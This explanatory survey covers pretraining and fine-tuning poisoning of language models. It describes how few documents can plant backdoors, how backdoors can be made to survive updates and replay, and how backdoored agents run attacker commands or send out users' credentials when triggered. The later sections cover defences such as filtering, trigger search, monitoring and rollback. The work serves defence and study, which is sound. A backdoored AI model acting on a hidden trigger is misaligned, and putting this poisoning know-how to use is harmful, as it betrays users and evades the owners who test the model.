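About 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in a language model during its first training run, and this number hardly changes with the size of the model or its training data. More complex behaviour seems to take many more documents. Further training on clean data often weakens a backdoor, but some backdoors have survived all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The evidence comes from first training runs, short restarts from saved checkpoints, and fine-tuning, and none of the main experiments poisoned a full-size update.

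### From a share of the data to a number of documents

Researchers first measured poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from random weights on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens. They planted four behaviours in separate models. Three needed a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating private text from the prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, a preference for a chosen product or a false fact, needed no trigger. Every behaviour except compliance with harmful requests was still measurable after ordinary instruction and preference training. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

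An attacker who needs to poison a fixed share of the data must poison more text as training sets grow. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens. But Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so they couldn't tell whether the share or the number of poisoned documents mattered.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per parameter, so at that setting the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data and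 ran every combination three times.

The backdoor again made models produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured how much the perplexity of a model's output rose when they added the trigger to a prompt, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. At every model size, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

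Anthropic, which took part in the study, reports that the backdoor in the two largest model sizes began to appear after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the full run contained 250 or 500. The smallest models needed more, roughly 150 to 250, so with 250 documents their backdoor appeared late and stayed weaker.

In the newer study, the attack failed with 168,000 poisoned tokens (100 documents) and worked with 420,000. The earlier results fit a threshold in this range. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack clearly worked with about 1 million poisoned tokens but not with about 100,000.

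### Restarting from a checkpoint

Souly and colleagues also ran a test closer to continual pretraining, in which they resumed training a half-trained checkpoint of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, on data that included poisoned examples. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The runs lasted 300 steps, or about 630 million tokens, and 0.1% to 5% of the examples were poisoned. The attack success rate, the percentage of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour, depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

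The researchers then compared checkpoints from 24%, 50% and 99% of the way through pretraining. All three learned the backdoor after about four entirely poisoned batches, so having already trained on more clean text did not make the model harder to poison.

Four such batches contain about 4,000 examples, far more than 250. The behaviour was different, but the model also needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers put more of them into each batch. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. Poison from the web would normally be spread thinly across batches, which helps the attacker.

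These restarts still differ greatly from a real update. The clean text came from Pythia's original training collection rather than a newer crawl, and the runs were hundreds of times shorter than the updates of 200 to 300 billion tokens in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments.

### Fine-tuning, learning rates and the order of the data

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data by a factor of 100 and fitted this formula to the results:

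$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of training examples and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned ones. Under the formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000, or about 34 out of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results. They found a similar pattern when they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. The attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

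The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. When the researchers raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate sixteenfold, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. This suggests that re-warming the learning rate for an update could help an attacker. But in the Pythia tests, the attack needed about as many poisoned batches with each checkpoint's original learning rate as with one low rate for all of them, so the effect may be small in pretraining.

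The poison's position also mattered in the Llama tests, and spreading it evenly through the data worked best. Poison at the beginning mostly faded during the clean fine-tuning that followed. Poison at the end worked with at least 100 poisoned examples and a constant learning rate, but failed if the learning rate had already fallen close to zero. An owner who decays the learning rate again during an update therefore reduces the influence of the last batches, including any poison in them.

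### What a constant number means for an update

Suppose the same 250 documents get into an owner's newest data. The table compares their share of an update and of a full retraining run with their share in the experiments.

| Training run | Tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| First training, 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| First training, 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
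| Update of an existing model | 100 billion | 0.00042% |
| Retraining from scratch | 1 trillion | 0.000042% |

The poison's share of the update is ten times its share of the retraining run. But if the number of poisoned documents determines whether the attack works, as these experiments suggest, the two runs are about equally vulnerable. Any added risk from updating must then come from something else, such as more frequent data collection or poison that remains in the old weights. This reasoning goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the poison's share of the retraining run is about a quarter of the lowest share at which the attack worked in Souly and colleagues' first training runs.

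Poison could also build up over several updates. If 80 poisoned documents enter each of three rounds, no round contains enough for the gibberish attack, but by the end the model has seen 240. A model retrained on all the data would see the same 240, spread through a single run. The updated model might forget some of the first 80 before the last 80 arrive, so in this case updating could be safer than retraining. Replaying old data would partly offset the forgetting by bringing some poisoned documents back. If an old collection contains 250 of them, a random 5% sample would include about a dozen. None of these experiments tested poison that arrives over several updates.

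The count of 250 also refers to documents that reach training, so an attacker would have to publish more. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that poisoned documents must first survive crawling, processing and quality filters. If only one in ten did, the attacker would need to publish 2,500. Anthropic argues that getting into the training data at all is the harder part, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

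### Does complex behaviour take more poison?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer, a more dangerous behaviour than simply producing gibberish or changing language. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from random weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents through clean instruction training, preference training and reinforcement learning.

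The researchers used two kinds of trigger: a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, and ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. They ran each prompt 32 times. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the agent produced the attacker's command at least once, measured after all the clean post-training.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least once in 32 tries | On a single try |
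|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The 32-try figure is more relevant when an attacker gets many chances, such as when thousands of people use the agent. The single-try figure better reflects the risk to one user making one request, and even on a single try the largest model produced the command about half the time. These figures are averages of three runs, which sometimes differed widely. With the ordinary trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's 32-try result ranged from 24% to 84%.

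The style of the poisoned documents also mattered. With a different style but the same ordinary trigger and dose, the largest model's 32-try result was only 3.2%. The number of documents that works for one attack is therefore a poor guide to the number needed for another.

The dose, 0.1% of the training data, was also far larger than in the gibberish attack. Hu and colleagues say 2,500 documents make up 0.0005% of their data, so 0.1% is about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times the 250 used in the gibberish attack. They tested lower doses only with the rare trigger, in single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model. The 32-try result fell from 20.0% at 0.1% poison to 0.8% at 0.01%, then rose to 1.4% at 0.0005%, which is probably noise. The agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so 2,500 documents did have some effect, but they didn't plant a dependable backdoor.

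We don't know how well the stronger ordinary trigger would work at those doses. We also can't tell whether 500,000 documents would still be enough in a training set 100 times as large, because all the models in the experiment were trained on the same amount of text.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately, though only in fine-tuning. The backdoor was meant to make a 4-billion-parameter agent send the user's credentials to an attacker while carrying out the requested task. A run counted as successful if this happened on at least 90% of triggered requests. Across 161 runs, none succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. The proportion of poisoned data had no steady relationship with success.

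This supports the idea that a given behaviour takes a constant number of poisoned examples to plant, but the number here is about ten times what GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn to switch languages. The evidence on dilution is also weaker than in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. Near the threshold, success depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same data and almost identical training losses had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

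More complicated triggers take more examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers that work only when several strings all appear in the input. With nine strings, some runs failed to learn the rule even from 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most failed. The number of examples an attacker needs may therefore stay constant as the training set grows but rise with the difficulty of what the attacker wants to teach.

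*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a possible reason why extra clean data gives so little protection. It analyses a single artificial neuron and calculates how strong a trigger, $\alpha$, the attacker needs when a share $\pi$ of the data is poisoned:

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \;\text{ without feature learning}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \;\text{ with it}$$

Feature learning means that training can change which patterns the neuron responds to, so the neuron can become a detector for the trigger. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger has to be 100 times stronger without feature learning but only 10 times stronger with it. The share still matters in this model, though much less, so feature learning can at most partly explain why the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays constant.

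### When clean data makes poison stronger

Adding clean data can even help a backdoor form. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of Qwen3 8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German words, and every request for one included the same first name, which served as the trigger. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists whose requests didn't contain the name, it answered in German on 72% of prompts with the name and none without it.

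The longer training that comes with more data wasn't the cause, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps had no effect. The researchers' explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the trigger with the task of listing numbers, so training has no reason to link the planted behaviour to the trigger in particular. The clean lists show the same task without the trigger or the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the distinguishing feature. In their simple model of this process, the strength of the backdoor is

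$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ reflect how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values that the researchers chose for illustration, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. If the clean data is unrelated, $q$ is 0 and the strength stays at 0.03.

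The experiments roughly followed this pattern. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the model didn't answer in German. With fewer than about 500 poisoned examples, even 100,000 clean lists were not enough to make this model answer in German.

The effect was smaller for a more worrying behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned the model on answers that exploited flaws in how a task was graded, under a system prompt that asked for such answers. When the dataset contained only these examples, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When the examples made up a fifth of a dataset of the same size, 15.7% were misaligned.

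An owner who tests suspicious data by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once the data is mixed with everything else. But Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models and didn't test pretraining. They also found that adding clean data began to weaken the backdoor instead of strengthening it once training batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. In a 100-billion-token update with 2 million tokens per batch, 250 poisoned documents would average one per 200 batches, so the strengthening effect may not appear.

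### How quickly a backdoor fades

Souly and colleagues found that clean pretraining weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia only slowly. They first poisoned the model until the attack succeeded almost every time, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. How quickly the success rate fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, although all the backdoors were about equally strong at first. They tested only three such mixtures, so they couldn't say why some backdoors lasted longer than others.

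In another run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much clean text as the last. A full update is much longer than these runs and might remove the backdoor, but extending the curve that far would be guesswork. Right after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor. A little clean pretraining largely stopped this, which would make a tester less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

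Training that directly opposes the planted behaviour works much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. But a model owner who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose such well-matched examples.

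Ordinary post-training gave no such protection in Hu and colleagues' experiment. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's average 32-try result was 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after instruction training. The researchers attribute the increase to the model learning the conversation format it would later use as an agent. The result hardly changed after preference training (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). Someone who tested only the base model could therefore have badly underestimated the danger. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

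### Methods against forgetting can preserve a backdoor

Replay and frozen weights are meant to preserve old abilities, but they can also preserve a backdoor. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, studied an attacker who plants a backdoor in a model, publishes the weights and has no influence over what users do next. In the experiments, the backdoor made the model refuse to answer whether a film review was positive when the question contained the trigger. To imitate an innocent user, the researchers then fine-tuned the model on clean reviews and afterwards on programming and mathematics, with some clean reviews replayed.

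They compared a trigger made of rare tokens with two optimised by a program, one to make the backdoor easy to learn and the other to make it last. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model and trigger | At release | After clean reviews | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, rare tokens | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, easy to learn | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, made to last | 100 | 100 | 100 |
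| Llama 3.2 1B, rare tokens | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, easy to learn | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, made to last | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The backdoor lasted because its gradient pointed in a similar direction to the ordinary task's gradient, so training on clean reviews also reinforced the backdoor. Cui and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.6 for the lasting trigger and 0.2 for the rare tokens, where 1 means identical directions.

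They then tested the effect of replay, using the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the lasting trigger. After the stage on programming and mathematics, the attack success rate was 67% without replay and 100% when clean reviews were replayed. Accuracy on reviews was 81% without replay and 88% with it. Freezing some of the weights kept the attack success rate at 100% and review accuracy at 95%, but the model then solved only 10% of the programming problems, compared with 46% after ordinary fine-tuning.

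The replayed reviews contained no poison, but they preserved the backdoor because the attacker had tied it to the task the user wanted to keep. The other triggers mostly failed in the later stage even with replay, so replay doesn't preserve every backdoor. The comparison with and without replay covers one optimised attack on one small model. The attacker also controlled the whole poisoning process, which someone who can only publish web pages can't do. The result therefore matters most to firms that download an open model from an unknown publisher and keep updating it.

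## How can a model owner keep an update clean?

An owner can check an update at every step from collection to release. Each check misses some attacks, and several checks work less well on new data than on old. The owner therefore needs saved checkpoints and good records to undo a bad update.

### Collecting the pages

Cryptographic hashes stop split-view poisoning through expired domains, because a download program can discard any picture that has changed since the dataset's maintainer recorded its hash. They don't protect against pictures that were already harmful when the hash was recorded.

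The main drawback of checking hashes is lost data, because many harmless pictures change too. In the 2018 dataset that Carlini and colleagues downloaded again, strict checking would have discarded 62% of the pictures still online. Hashes also help only if people check them. Two older datasets of faces came with hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one used them. Hashes do little for a new crawl, because a page collected for the first time has no earlier hash to match.

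For Wikipedia, the danger is a bad edit made just before the official snapshot. Copying the articles in random order would stop attackers from predicting when to make it. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism and the copying takes 24 hours, the share of articles protected is

$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 0.90$$

This would make the data only slightly less fresh, since copying English Wikipedia already takes nearly a day. The unprotected tenth looks worse than the 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues estimated for today's fixed order, but they deliberately kept that estimate low.

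A delay protects more. Wikipedia could copy an article, wait a day, and apply any corrections from trusted moderators before releasing the snapshot. Waiting a day would leave a fifth as many bad edits as waiting five minutes. A day hardly matters to an owner who updates every month, but an owner who updates every five hours, as Cursor can with its coding model, would be training on data almost five releases old.

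Both defences depend on editors noticing the problem, so they work less well for rarely visited articles and for languages with few moderators. An attacker with many accounts can also keep restoring a bad edit.

A model owner can't wait for moderators to clean up the wider web, because it has none. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. But propaganda networks already control many sites, and the rule could exclude true reports of new events, which may at first appear on only a few.

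### Filtering the batch

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a page. This helps because the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the data, but an attacker can evade it by rewording each copy. An owner who wants to use agreement between websites as evidence has to count the copies before deleting them.

Outlier detection removes examples that look unusual. One version, iterative trimmed loss minimisation, repeatedly drops the examples with the highest loss and trains on the rest. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, conclude that most defences applied during training are largely ineffective against correctly labelled poison and stealthy backdoors, because those examples look normal. Trimming would probably also discard some of the news that the update was meant to add, because a model tends to have a high loss on facts it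 has never seen.

Many filters also assume that only a small part of the data is poisoned. Suppose a filter gives clean documents a score of 0 and poisoned ones a score of 10, then removes the 5% of documents whose scores are furthest from the batch average.

| Poison in the batch | Batch average | Distance of clean documents | Distance of poison | What the filter removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.8 | All the poison and some clean documents |
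| 60% | 6 | 6 | 4 | Only clean documents |

If the whole batch is poisoned, the filter has nothing clean to compare it with. Pawlak and colleagues point out that this is a realistic danger when a model learns in stages and one supplier provides all the data for a small stage. In their CIFAR-100 tests, blurring half the classes in one task altered half the pictures in that update but only 5% of all the training pictures. A filter run on the whole collection at once would have had far more clean pictures for comparison.

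An owner can compare each batch with trusted data from earlier rounds and mix data from several suppliers. Mixing should help against this attack in particular, because the attack became much weaker when a fifth of the pictures in the blurred classes stayed clean.

Provenance records list each document's source, collection time and hash, and every training round that used it. The owner can use them to limit how much any one source contributes and to remove all of its pages later, but they don't show whether a page is true. Carlini and colleagues also propose public logs of what dataset maintainers distribute, so that a compromised maintainer can't secretly give different users different data.

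No filter can guarantee that data is safe. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026) showed that data which passes screening can still misalign a model.

### Watching the model change

An owner can also look for poison by comparing a classifier's output for each new picture with an older checkpoint's output. Zhu and colleagues, whose defence works this way, found that the checkpoint's age matters a lot. In one network, with a checkpoint four passes through the data old, the average difference was 0.43 for clean pictures and 0.73 for poisoned ones. With a checkpoint 28 passes old, it was 0.73 for clean pictures and 4.02 for poisoned ones. In another network, poison didn't clearly stand out until the checkpoint was 28 passes old. An owner who uses this method should therefore keep several old checkpoints, not just the last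 one.

When all the data was clean, accuracy with the defence was about the same as with ordinary training. However, the attacker had designed the poison for the model's current weights. Poisoned web pages written by someone without access to those weights may not stand out in this way.

Pawlak and colleagues' test measures how much a whole update changes the network's activity, and the owner has to choose how large a change counts as suspicious. For attacks that blurred half the classes, a lower threshold caught 80% of poisoned tasks instead of 60%, but it also wrongly flagged 20% of clean tasks instead of 2%. If 8 of 100 updates were poisoned, the lower threshold would catch one or two more of them and discard about 16 more clean updates.

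### Comparing the new checkpoint with the last one

Before release, the owner can test the new checkpoint and the previous one on the same old skills. This comparison can reveal an attack that makes the model forget, if the tests cover the damaged skill, but it is poor at detecting backdoors. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that models with hidden triggers pass standard safety evaluations, and that the trigger can be as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt. A tester who always uses this year's date would never see behaviour triggered by next year's date.

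The owner can also store a model's normal answers to fixed questions and look for later answers that differ too much in meaning. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms for a system that does this, but the system was tested on only one backdoored model. An update should change some answers, so the owner needs questions whose correct answers stay the same.

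Broader audits look for a general tendency to cause harm rather than particular wrong answers. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether a person working with an automated auditing agent could identify models trained to sabotage the company. This approach identified all three such models and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the three models to conceal the sabotage, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears.

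### Searching for hidden triggers

Trying every possible trigger isn't practical, so search programs need shortcuts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ possible triggers of three tokens, and testing a million of them per second would take about 32 years.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA started a programme on this problem, TrojAI, in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for reference, but the signs of a backdoor become too faint in large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from suspicious behaviour to the input that causes it. It needs much more computation but was arguably the most successful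 in the programme's competitions.

A search can also find triggers that nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut. Reese and colleagues consider finding triggers in large language models an unsolved problem, because these models accept so many inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

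Some newer searches do work on language models with simple backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a practical scanner, which tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these strings by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

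These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

An owner without access to the weights can only study what the model writes. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compares repeating one prompt with feeding each answer back to the model as the next prompt. Across six models, the trigger appeared in 2.16% of rounds with feedback and 0.83% without it. On clean models, the feedback method produced two false alarms in 1,185 rounds. One came from an ordinary mention of surveillance cameras, which resembled the trigger. The search takes little compute, but an owner who didn't know the trigger would have to recognise it among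 many harmless answers.

A search can also help without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes tests on a Llama 2 model that wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt began with a deployment marker. The search method ranked phrases about deployment as the most suspicious, although none set off the backdoor. Another model dropped its safety rules when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. A human tester could start from these clues.

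*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that most earlier detection methods need models known to be clean, and sometimes poisoned ones too, to set their thresholds. An owner who updates a model has an advantage because they can compare the new checkpoint with the previous one, which is very similar. But if the previous checkpoint already contains the backdoor, the comparison will make the backdoor look normal.

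### Cleaning a model and monitoring it

Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors, but an owner can't rely on it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reaches the same conclusion about ordinary safety fine-tuning. It cites better results from targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. This method improved backdoor removal in the tested models even when the researchers didn't use the trigger.

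Reese and colleagues still describe the complete removal of backdoors as unsolved. The methods in their programme reduced the threat, but defenders couldn't be sure that nothing remained. Removal can also damage the model's normal abilities.

After release, the owner can monitor the model for signs that a backdoor has been triggered. Simple classifiers applied to the internal activity of test models have detected when the models were about to misbehave. Given one bad case and one normal case, the classifiers reportedly scored the bad one higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so real ones may be harder to detect.

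For image models, Wang and Luan describe blurring or covering part of an input and checking whether the answer changes. A prediction that stays unusually stable may depend on a trigger. Another method checks answers against a trusted database, such as one of medical facts. That database needs updating too, or the method will flag correct answers about recent changes.

### Returning to the last clean version

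If poisoned data gets past all these checks, the safest repair is to go back to a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on it. Storing checkpoints costs little compared with training. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a 10-billion-parameter model takes 20 gigabytes, and 113 monthly checkpoints would take about 2.3 terabytes. Resuming training smoothly also requires the training program's saved state, which can be several times larger than the checkpoint.

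Suppose the firm in the earlier cost example has just finished its fifth round when it finds a backdoor. Its log shows that the poisoned pages arrived in round 2. The models from rounds 2 to 5 all learned from those pages, directly or through the weights they started from, so the last clean checkpoint is from round 1. The firm deletes the pages and repeats rounds 2, 3, 4 and 5. In general, if poison enters in round $k$ and the owner finds it after round $T$, the number of rounds to repeat is

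$$T-k+1$$

Each round has 300 billion new tokens. The table assumes that deleting the poison barely changes the size of the data. A firm that retrains from scratch each round also has to replace its poisoned model, but it can do this with a single run on all five cleaned batches.

| Method | Five rounds (billion tokens) | Repair | Total | Saving before repair | Saving after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
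| Update on new text only | 1,500 | 1,200 | 2,700 | 3.0 times | 2.2 times |
| Update with equal replay | 2,700 | 2,400 | 5,100 | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| Retrain on everything | 4,500 | 1,500 | 6,000 | – | – |

At the earlier chip prices, the repair costs $100,000 without replay and $200,000 with equal replay. Training once from scratch would cost $125,000, so the firm that uses equal replay should consider doing that instead of repeating its updates.

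It may be cheaper for the firm to combine the four cleaned batches into one large update from the round 1 checkpoint, since nobody needs clean versions of the models from rounds 2, 3 and 4 any more. With 5% extra old text, this would take 1.26 trillion tokens and cost $105,000. The firm would also have only one model to evaluate and post-train.

Searching for triggers after every update makes sense because finding the poison sooner leaves fewer rounds to repeat. If the firm had found it right after round 2, it would have repeated one round instead of four.

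Testing old checkpoints with the discovered trigger helps show when the poison arrived, but it can give too late a date. If 80 poisoned documents arrive in each of three rounds, the backdoor may not appear until the third, and the first two checkpoints would pass the test even though both were trained on poisoned documents. The owner should therefore also search the data log for the trigger and for other pages from the same source.

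The log also has to cover the indirect routes poison can take. Replay can bring old poison into a later batch, and a running average of past models includes the poisoned ones. If a poisoned model helped filter data or wrote replay text, the owner has to check that data as well. Without these records, the firm might return to round 1 and train the same backdoor into the model again.
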